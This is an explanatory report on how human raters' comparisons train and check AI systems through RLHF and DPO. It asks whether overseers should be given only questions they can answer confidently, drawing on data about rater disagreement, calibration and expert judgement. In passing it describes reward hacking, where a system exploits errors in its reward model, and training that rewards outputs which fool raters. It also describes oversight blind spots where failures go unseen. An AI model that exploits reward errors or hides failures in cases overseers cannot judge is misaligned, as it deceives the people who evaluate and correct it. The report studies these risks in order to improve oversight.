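# Should Human Overseers Be Asked Only Questions They Can Answer Confidently?

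## How human judgements train AI, and the case for asking only easy questions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write down exactly what a good output is. They cannot, for example, write a few lines of code to check whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone, as they could to check a sum. So they hire raters, or overseers, who compare two outputs and pick the better one. Developers also use such judgements to check a system after training.

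Someone has to decide which comparisons the raters see. Raters answer easy ones quickly and consistently, but they hesitate, guess and disagree on hard ones, which makes it appealing to leave those out. The confidence rule, as this report calls it, is to ask raters only questions they can answer confidently, or to use only their confident answers. Under this rule, an AI system's failures may go unseen in the cases raters find hard.

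### From a comparison to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses one real comparison as a running example. A user asks whether the system knows who the South African president is. The language model Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer. The training process receives only that preference from the rater, without a score, a reason or a corrected answer. A rater who follows the news can choose in seconds, but others have to look up the answer or go by the tone.

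For a language model, RLHF usually has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people. In the second, raters compare pairs of answers, because choosing the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Developers then train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. The reward model is typically a second language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and answer. In the third stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that its answers receive high rewards.

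The link between rewards and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

The difference between the two rewards is the reward gap. Suppose for now that the rewards are the true ones, the scores that the rater's choices follow. With a true gap of 0, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. With a gap of 0.2, exp(−0.2) is about 0.82 and the chance of preferring A is 55%. With a gap of 3, it is 95%. Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the estimated rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula depends only on gaps, so adding ten points to every reward would leave the probabilities the same.

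The formula predicts almost no mistakes when the true gap is large, but people make careless mistakes at any gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled the approach up to modern neural networks, therefore assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This caps the predicted chance of a correct choice at 95%. Raters also differ in how well they can see a gap. A common extension, which Liu and colleagues describe, multiplies the true gap by a number for the rater's reliability. A rater with reliability 1 who faces a true gap of 0.2 picks the better output 55% of the time, and so does a rater with reliability one-fifteenth who faces a true gap of 3. Both are near ties, meaning comparisons on which a rater (or a group of raters) is close to evenly split. Nobody can tell from the answers to such a comparison alone whether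 the outputs are almost equally good or whether one is much better and the rater can't see it.

The reinforcement learning stage depends heavily on the reward model. The algorithm pushes the system towards whatever earns high estimated rewards, including kinds of output that no rater compared. Where the estimates are wrong, the system can exploit the error instead of improving, which researchers call reward hacking. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty that grows as the system drifts from the version produced by supervised fine-tuning. The penalty helps with stability but adds no information about what people want.

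Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal, high reward minus a penalty for drift, and used the fact that its ideal solution has a known form. The ideal system gives each answer with a probability proportional to

(starting model's probability of the answer) × exp(reward / β)

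where β sets the strength of the penalty. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the probabilities: it equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the ideal system's probability and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt, so that awkward term cancels. What remains is

reward gap = β × [log(new probability of A / old probability of A) − log(new probability of B / old probability of B)]

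DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the system directly on the comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used DPO to train its Llama 3 language model, with β set to 0.1. At that setting, if training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the implied gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 53%. DPO simplifies the computation, but someone still has to choose which pairs to show people, because the system learns what they want from those comparisons.

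### Two fields that bear on the choice

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people label, so that fewer labels are needed. In RLHF, it picks the comparisons whose answers should improve the reward model most. This often conflicts with the confidence rule. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) seeks out near ties, on the reasoning that the most ambiguous pairs are the informative ones. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and sent raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks.

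Scalable oversight is a set of methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they cannot judge unaided. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher says that ordinary RLHF and DPO assume people can more or less evaluate what a model does. The field exists because that assumption may stop holding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists two common themes: giving the weaker overseer more computing power, and having capable systems debate each other. These are still research methods, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production. Scalable oversight tries to extend what raters can judge, whereas the confidence rule, in its simplest form, asks them only questions they can already answer confidently.

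### Four forms of the confidence rule

Developers can predict which questions will be easy and ask only those. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) makes the case with the example of a household robot that must learn how fast its owner wants it to move, where every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely at first. A question that splits the range in half would rule out the most possibilities, so the robot asks whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The owner can't tell the two apart. The paper instead scores questions by information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about what the rater wants. This favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give. The same problem arose in *DAPPER* (2025), where participants were shown the most similar pairs of robot behaviours and could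 not tell the two behaviours apart in about 60% of the pairs. *CLARIFY* (2025) trains robots on pairs chosen because human labellers can tell them apart.

Newer versions often use an AI model as the rater. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains robots on the preferences of a vision-language model, which may decline to answer. A small predictor estimates the chance that the model will answer, and the algorithm multiplies each question's information gain by that chance. A question worth half a unit of information with a 90% chance of an answer therefore ranks above one worth 1 unit with a 20% chance. For text, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collects answers to each prompt from a pool of 30 language models, estimates their rewards, and favours pairs of answers whose rewards plausibly differ by a large amount. A large language model then compares the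 answers in each pair.

Developers can also ask raters every question and discard the weak preferences. Meta's raters marked their preferred Llama 3 response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta trained on the top two grades and discarded pairs with similar responses. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses an estimated reward gap instead of a rater's grade. It removes pairs whose gap doesn't exceed a set threshold, then keeps the four pairs with the largest gaps for each instruction. The two filters can keep different pairs, because a reward model may estimate a wide gap where a person would see none.

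Answers that amount to "can't tell" get similar treatment. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of one or two seconds each. If a person called them equally good, the pair was recorded as a 50/50 preference, but if the person said the clips could not be compared, it was left out. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter procedure at the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, with a separate option for "Neither response is valid". A single vote for that option removed the pair. The developers kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. Pairs whose average rounded to zero stayed in the public dataset but were not used to train the reward model.

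Wang and colleagues suggest that large disagreement means either that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. Discarding a pair may lose little if the task is a matter of taste, but if some raters missed a flaw that others caught, the filter removes an example of a flaw that is easy to miss. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) filters a bit more carefully, though its judges are AI models. It sends pairs with tied scores or widely split judges to a second review and discards only those that are still ambiguous. It also deliberately keeps some pairs whose scores are only one point apart.

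The remaining form splits a hard question into easy ones. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) did this for the dialogue system Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They broke "good dialogue" down into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". A rater would see one rule, try to talk the system into breaking it, and then report whether it had. Raters also picked the best response overall. Such checklists are now a common training signal. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses them in place of a single overall preference, with an AI model doing the marking. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats splitting one broad objective into "atomic checklist items" as a design choice in its own right. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes more ambitious schemes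 that divide a hard evaluation into subproblems people can supervise and recombine.

A developer who filters comparisons after labelling can go back to the discarded ones, while one who selects questions in advance may never learn how raters would have answered the rest. Splitting a hard question into a list of smaller ones still addresses the hard case, but can miss anything the list doesn't cover. It is difficult to say how common each practice is at the large companies. Nathan Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process, and notes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

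### The argument in four premises

The confidence rule has practical appeal because raters' time is expensive and muddled answers seem to waste it. But the argument that the rule is also safe depends on all of the following.

1. A rater's confidence is a good sign that the answer is right.
2. Answers to doubtful questions teach little or do harm.
3. What is learnt from confident answers carries over to questions not asked.
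4. The questions left out hold no more than their share of serious failures.

Keeping only the comparisons that raters feel sure about makes the labels more accurate only if raters are right more often when they feel sure. Suppose they feel sure about half of their comparisons, and are right on 95% of those and 60% of the rest. Dropping the doubtful half raises the accuracy of the labels from about 78% to 95%. But if raters are right 78% of the time however they feel, the same filter discards half the data without making the labels more accurate. The problem is worse if some outputs make raters confidently wrong, for example because a false answer reads well. Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, but errors that raters share do not, and a filter on confidence would keep them. Training would then reward the system for producing more of whatever fooled people.

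If a reward model can learn from answers that overseers are unsure of, then asking only easy questions means the developer either pays for more labels than necessary or ends up with a reward model that is poor at fine distinctions. A developer might reasonably accept this inefficiency by itself in return for a simpler process.

The premise that lessons from easy questions carry over to hard ones, which researchers study as easy-to-hard generalisation, can fail in a way that is hard to notice. In the South African president example, GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious than its rival. A reward model could learn from that comparison that raters prefer correct answers or that they prefer long, hedged ones, since either would explain the rater's choice equally well. A comparison between a short, correct answer and a long, careful, wrong one with a hard-to-spot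 mistake would distinguish the two. Raters would often be unsure about that comparison, so the confidence rule tends to exclude it. The reward model will still score such answers when the system produces them, and training will still use those scores.

If raters are asked only questions they can answer confidently, the number of serious failures they miss depends on where those failures fall. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are seriously bad, raters are unsure about 200, and the bad ones are spread evenly, a perfect review of the other 800 finds 16 and misses four. If 15 of the 20 are among the 200, the same review finds only five, and the system looks much safer than it is. The rule has then created a blind spot, a class of cases that never gets examined. This can happen unintentionally. While preparing coding examples for Llama 3, Meta's developers kept only those that an earlier version of the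 model had given full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark performance fell at first, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of the challenging prompts, and the developers had to revise answers to the hardest ones until they passed. Those were worked examples graded by a model, not comparisons made by people, but a filter on raters' confidence could shift the mix of questions in the same way.

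The last two premises interact differently in training than in checking. If lessons from easy questions carried over perfectly, it would matter little for training that failures cluster among the hard ones, since the system would have learnt to avoid those failures anyway. But an overseer who wants to check whether a finished system fails on hard cases has to examine some hard cases, however well the training went.

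## Why raters hesitate or disagree

Raters can split evenly for different reasons, but a rule that drops doubtful comparisons treats all these cases alike. The two outputs may be about equally good, which is a true tie. One output may be clearly better for reasons the raters can't see, which is a hidden difference. In a value conflict, raters understand both outputs but weigh goals differently. Sometimes raters didn't read carefully, or the question was unclear.

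### The same vote for different reasons

Suppose ten raters judge each of the following comparisons, and each time five prefer output A and five prefer output B.

A user wants a two-line birthday message for a colleague. Both outputs are friendly and correct, but neither is memorable. This is a true tie, so raters pick more or less at random and might pick the other one tomorrow.

Another user wants a spreadsheet formula for the monthly repayment on a loan. Output A is correct. Output B uses the yearly interest rate instead of the monthly rate, so the repayment comes out much too high, but its explanation is easier to follow. Two raters test both formulas and choose A. The other eight judge by the explanations, and five of them choose B. The vote is tied even though two raters know the answer, because the difference is hidden from those who don't test the formulas.

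A third user's mother has dementia and keeps asking when her husband, who died years ago, is coming home. Output A advises gently telling her the truth each time, while Output B advises changing the subject to spare her the grief. All ten raters understand the choice, but they split evenly between putting honesty first and putting comfort first, so this is a value conflict.

A fourth user types "Tell me about Mercury". Output A describes the planet and output B describes the metal. Half of the raters assume the user meant the planet and half assume the metal, so their disagreement comes from the unclear question.

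Carelessness can produce a 5–5 vote even on a trivial question. Suppose output A adds up a bill correctly and output B doesn't. Four raters read both and choose A, while six click at random. About 9% of the time, one of those six picks A and the other five pick B, making the total 5–5.

The remedies for these splits differ:

| Comparison | More time | More expertise | More raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
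| Birthday message (true tie) | No change | No change | Vote stays near even |
| Loan formula (hidden difference) | Helps raters who know how to test a formula | Ten accountants would probably all choose A | Vote stays near even if the new raters resemble the old ones |
| Dementia advice (value conflict) | May make both sides surer | Nurses know how patients react, which may move some votes | Gives a more exact share for each side |
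| Mercury (unclear question) | Little change unless raters can ask what the user meant | Little change | Gives a more exact share for each reading |
| Adding up a bill (carelessness) | Settles it if raters use the time | No change | Moves the vote towards A as random clicks cancel out |

Hiring more raters is the easiest of these remedies to buy, but for most of the comparisons it only measures the split more precisely. Ten raters measure it poorly. If 60% of all possible raters preferred A, ten raters chosen at random would still split 5–5 about 20% of the time, compared with 25% if opinion were evenly divided. A thousand raters would estimate the share to within about three percentage points. But if they were like the original ten, the developer would still not know that one of the loan formulas is wrong.

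Standard reward modelling can't separate these cases either. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from rater to rater, but the basic Bradley-Terry formula represents all of this with one number, the reward gap. Fitted to a 5–5 vote alone, it always gives an estimated gap of 0. That is correct for the birthday message, but for the loan formulas it scores a wrong answer as highly as a right one. For the dementia advice, suppose the true gap is 3 in favour of A for half of the raters and 3 in favour of B for the other half. Each rater would then choose the answer they favour 95% of the time if asked repeatedly, so an estimated gap of 0 would be wrong for all of them.

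### How often raters disagree about chatbot responses

To find out which kinds of disagreement are common, researchers need several people's separate answers to the same comparison, but published datasets often contain only a combined answer. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual answers behind two large datasets, both made up mainly of requests from real users.

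MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four raters. A rater could call the responses tied or prefer one slightly or significantly. HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset from NVIDIA, has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters each. Its raters scored every response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred preferences from the scores, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so raters agree more in that version than in the full dataset.

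Zhang and colleagues called a pair of responses diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had a significant preference rather than a slight one. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, raters had significant preferences in opposite directions.

A single dissenter among four raters is enough to make a pair diverging, so these figures don't mean that raters were evenly split on 39% or 24% of the pairs. Suppose, leaving ties and strength of preference aside, that each rater independently had a 90% chance of choosing A. All four would choose A only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and nearly all of the remaining 34% would be split votes. So a fairly one-sided question can easily produce a diverging pair, and adding raters makes that more likely.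 The difference between the two datasets is also hard to interpret, because they differ in the number of raters and in what the raters had to do.

The paper also reports a measure that corrects for chance, quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa. It compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement one would expect if their answers were unrelated:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

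Quadratic weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for unrelated answers. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size. If one rater significantly prefers A and another significantly prefers B, they are four steps apart on MultiPref's scale, which counts as 16. If both preferences are slight, the raters are two steps apart, which counts as 4. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both of which are the kind of data developers use to teach a model what people want. Disagreement was therefore high, at about 73% and 61% of what unrelated answers would have produced.

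### What the disagreements were about

Zhang and colleagues identified ten causes of disagreement from a random sample of 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the authors then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to well over 100%. The table below lists the most common causes, with the corresponding kind of hard question described above in the last column.

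| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% | Value conflict, usually mild |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% | Value conflict, usually mild |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Value conflict, usually mild |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Value conflict or unclear question |
| Request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% | Unclear question |
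| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | Value conflict |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Hidden difference |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Raters who want a list of considerations and raters who want a quick answer can choose differently and both be sure of their choice. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). The user could have wanted either of the responses, one of which described itself as robust and scalable while the other showed a command prompt, as the real program would.

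One study concludes that most disagreements between raters come from individual preferences rather than error, and that length, complexity and unclear requests, among other factors, influence more than 75% of them. This is a good argument against treating every dissenting vote as noise. If half of all users like short answers and the other half don't, averaging everyone's votes doesn't reveal a correct length.

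Sorting the disagreements by cause gives weaker evidence that hidden differences are rare. Errors were already a cause in about one in seven of the diverging MultiPref pairs and one in four of those from HelpSteer2. The paper notes that raters can find errors hard to detect, or can differ about how much an error matters. The authors had to spot the errors themselves while assigning causes. If one rater caught a mistake in a long response and the authors missed it, they would have had little reason to attribute the disagreement to anything but length. The sorting was also fairly subjective. The authors' agreement on the full set of causes for a pair, measured with ordinary kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. That is higher than the agreement between raters, who had a different task, but it still leaves considerable room for disagreement about individual pairs.

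By the paper's figures, a developer who discarded every diverging pair would mostly lose disagreements about style, which the developer might well prefer to settle with a written policy. The developer would also lose some pairs where not every rater noticed an error in a response and, in MultiPref, many where raters disagreed about how a model should refuse a request.

### What reward models and AI judges do with split pairs

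A reward model might reflect such disagreement by giving the two responses similar scores. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model. They trained some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on each rater's answer separately. They tried the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

One of the models was trained on the combined ratings to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. Its estimated scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most raters called a tie. Where raters had significant preferences in opposite directions, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner than to the gap for a tie.

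The researchers also tested whether a small estimated gap could identify strongly diverging pairs. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller estimated gap than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority choices scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every rater's answer didn't help (0.438 and 0.489), and a much larger reward model from NVIDIA scored 0.400 on MultiPref. Reward models that predict a spread of scores did somewhat better.

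The estimated reward gap barely predicted whether raters agreed. Developers who filtered comparisons by this gap, perhaps to keep the clear cases, would have kept many strongly disputed pairs and removed many on which raters were united.

The Bradley-Terry models trained on majority choices matched individual raters' choices 66% of the time on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. No model that names a single winner could have scored 100%, because when four raters split 3–1 it can match at most three of them, and when they split 2–2 it can match only two. A low score on this measure therefore reflects the raters' disagreement as well as the model's mistakes.

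AI judges, language models that compare responses in place of people, had a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues used the judging instructions from a popular chatbot benchmark, under which the judge may also declare a tie:

| Pairs on which raters ... | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
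| diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge declared more ties when people did, so it could detect to some extent when two responses were equally good. It did not declare more ties on pairs where people strongly disagreed.

The judge also favored certain kinds of response on those pairs. When raters disagreed about whether a model should have complied with a request or refused it, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it tended to prefer one that suggested a solution or professional help over one that plainly said the model couldn't comply. On unclear requests, responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked the user to clarify. A developer who replaces divided human raters with a decisive AI judge gets clear labels, but on these questions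 the labels reflect the judge's own preferences.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that general tests of ability that use AI judges include only pairs of responses on which people largely agree. They tried a method for finding divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. Of the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge favoured the complying response every time. Another eight were unclear. In six of those, one of the tested models asked for clarification, and its response lost in five.

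Removing such prompts makes sense for a fair ranking of general ability, because a model that refuses dubious requests shouldn't lose marks for a policy that many people support. But it would be a bad way to choose cases for a safety check. Overseers especially need to examine whether a model should comply with dubious requests, and the filter would remove many of the prompts that raise this question.

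### When the raters are experts

Raters of everyday chat might disagree less if they knew more. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested people who knew their subject well. Their benchmark measures how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Nobody can look up which of two proposals is better, so the answer key is the judgement of experienced researchers.

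Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience took part, and four of them judged the proposals for each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. With two pairs per question, Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair.

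Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, and coin flips would have given 50%. Here is how agreement varied with stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement with outsiders. Overall agreement went from 53% to 49%, a difference that could easily be chance. Agreement was clearly above 50% only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. Requiring a difference of at least two points between the proposals' scores raised agreement further, to 83%, but left fewer than 20 comparisons between proposals for the same question.

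This is some of the best evidence in favour of the confidence rule. Strong confidence after a discussion picked out the judgements that other experts shared, but medium confidence was no better than weak at doing so. More than four-fifths of the comparisons failed the confidence test alone, which shows how much a filter can remove.

To get enough pairs for a benchmark, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions. They kept 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart, with no proposal appearing more than ten times. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so for this estimate they drew each proposal's score at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair and checked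 which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The best AI model at the time, Fable 5, matched the answer key 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41%, and almost all were close enough to 50% that chance could explain their scores. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and much lower on the 18 whose proposals answered the same question. The models tended to favor proposals that answered the question closely, although they and the researchers had been instructed not to focus on that.

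Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this test, even though both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

The comparison between people and models isn't quite even, because the answer key came from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a partner, whereas the models worked alone. The researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, since the schedule allowed 90 minutes of solo work and 60 minutes of discussion for every five questions. Even so, having all four researchers answer all 45 questions would take roughly 90 hours of expert time, or about an hour for each pair in the finished benchmark.

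The recorded discussions show why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 5% it was unclear how well the proposals answered the question. Carelessness and lack of clarity therefore account for more than a quarter of the disagreements, even among specialists. In 9% of cases, one researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work, which the partner could point out. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, a value conflict. The other 19% had other reasons. A language model helped sort the discussions into these groups, so the percentages may be imprecise.

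The largest group, at 23%, consisted of disagreements about facts that nobody involved could check, such as whether a technique would work in new settings or how future AI systems would behave. These are hidden differences too, but settling them would require running the experiment or waiting, not more reading or a better expert. In everyday chat, by contrast, length and formatting were the most common sources of disagreement. Filtering for agreement would therefore mostly remove disputes about style from a chatbot's training data, but it would remove many open factual questions from a set of research proposals.

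### Agreement is not accuracy

The score on Baig and colleagues' benchmark, which they call accuracy, measures how often a model agrees with one confident researcher. They acknowledge this, saying they had to treat human judgement as the truth because nothing better was available. A model could lose marks either for poor judgement or for seeing something the researchers missed, and the score would not show which.

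The arithmetic of agreement shows the problem. Suppose two raters are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two raters who judge independently which of two outputs is better will agree 68% of the time if each is right 80% of the time (0.64 + 0.04), and also if each is right only 20% of the time (0.04 + 0.64). Confident researchers agreed at this same rate after discussion. A developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone which kind of raters they have. Most people would assume the raters are right 80% of the time, usually with good reason, but that assumption is less safe when both outputs come from a system that training has pushed towards whatever raters like.

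Raters' errors are also unlikely to be fully independent. If two raters are both persuaded by the clear explanation next to the wrong loan formula, they will agree and both be wrong. Experts who trained in the same places and read the same papers may also share mistakes, and the ten researchers in TASTE came from one fellowship programme and one research centre.

Raters can also have good judgement despite low agreement. By the same formula, raters who agree only 53% of the time could each be right 62% of the time. Each answer is weak evidence, but the majority of enough independent answers would usually be right. When a question involves a value conflict, raters can disagree without any of them being wrong.

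Researchers can avoid rater disagreement when they can measure the results of a choice. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate AI agent carried out. The score depended on the experiments' results, so nobody had to judge the plans. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with less than half the compute (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37). An earlier version, Opus 5, had scored near chance on TASTE.

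The two benchmarks' results are compatible, because designing experiments for a set problem is a different skill from judging which problem deserves the effort, and the models are different versions. But a developer who saw only the TASTE scores might conclude that AI models have poor research judgement in general, even though the best model beats the experts on at least one part of the job. Much safety research has no score of the kind Sherburn used, so Baig and colleagues used agreement instead.

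### Telling the kinds apart

A developer can't tell from the votes alone why raters split evenly on a comparison. Asking the same raters again after a few weeks, without reminding them of their first answers, would help explain some of the splits. Raters who weigh honesty and comfort differently should mostly repeat their choices, while raters facing a true tie should often switch. But raters who guessed about a hidden difference will also switch, and those who all relied on the same misleading clue will not.

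Asking raters for a short reason is more informative than collecting only votes or scores. Of the ten raters who judged the loan formulas, the two who tested them could have written that B's repayment was far too high, and anyone with a spreadsheet could then have checked. The 5–5 vote counts each of their answers the same as each of the other eight, which were based on impressions of the explanations. Unlike the scores, the recorded conversations in TASTE showed which disagreements came from a misreading and which came from different expectations about an experiment.

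Raters' reasons can't reveal a difference that none of them noticed. If none of the ten raters had tested the formulas, they would all have written something sensible about the explanations, and the comparison would have looked like a matter of taste. To find such a difference, the developer needs something the raters lack, such as a specialist, a test or the actual outcome.

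## Whether confident answers are correct answers

The first premise behind the confidence rule is that a rater's confidence is a good sign that the answer is right. Some experiments support this, but in others people became more confident in wrong answers.

### Calibration, and errors that more raters can't fix

Calibration is the match between how sure a judge is and how often that judge is right. As *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) defines it, about a fraction p of predictions made with confidence p should be correct. A well-calibrated rater who is 80% sure of each of 50 answers gets about 40 of them right.

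The confidence rule can work even when raters are imperfectly calibrated. Suppose a rater is right on 80% of the answers they call 95% certain and on 55% of those they call 70% certain. This rater is overconfident, but a developer who keeps only the answers called 95% certain still gets more accurate labels, though the developer would overestimate how accurate they are. That may be tolerable in training, where more accurate labels still help. It matters more in a safety check, where someone will act on the error rate.

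People are often more accurate when they are more confident. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026), five people predicted structural features of languages from written evidence and recorded how confident they were. Across 180 items, their accuracy rose consistently with their confidence. Individuals had an average F1 score of 0.963 (1 is perfect), and their majority vote scored 0.987. The vote closed about two-thirds of the gap between the individual average and a perfect score, as one would expect if different people made mistakes on different items.

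If nine raters make random, independent errors and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A systematic error pushes raters in the same direction. If a false answer reads so well that each rater has only a 30% chance of rejecting it, the majority is right about 10% of the time. As more raters are added, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

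Statistical methods for combining votes don't solve this. The best-known method, the Dawid-Skene model from 1979, uses the pattern of votes to estimate how each rater tends to err, without an answer key. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that this model and its extensions assume raters err independently, given the true answer. AI judges that share training data violate this assumption, and so do people who fall for the same trick. If eight raters are fooled and one isn't, such a method will tend to rate the one who was right as less reliable.

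Even a rater's inconsistency may not be random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human feedback and found that inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These results don't show which verdicts were right, but a developer who drops unreliable raters may be changing the overall judgments in the data as well as removing noise.

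### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied how this tendency affects people who judge an AI system's answers on subjects they don't know.

Recchia and colleagues began by going through the transcripts of a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. People who answered a factual question correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who got it wrong (5.6), and people did best when they sent none. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper, reports a wider gap in a repeat of the experiment (3.6 messages against 5.8). These findings cast doubt on what had looked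 like evidence that people can catch a model's mistakes by questioning it.

These figures don't show that questioning the model did any harm, because hard questions probably lead to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise went along with the model. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, as long as they know different things. It is also close to the confidence rule, since the person judges only what they feel sure about and accepts the model's answer on the rest. The strategy helps less as models come to know everything the person knows. The pattern didn't appear in a reading task where participants had too little time to read the story, and so had little knowledge of their own.

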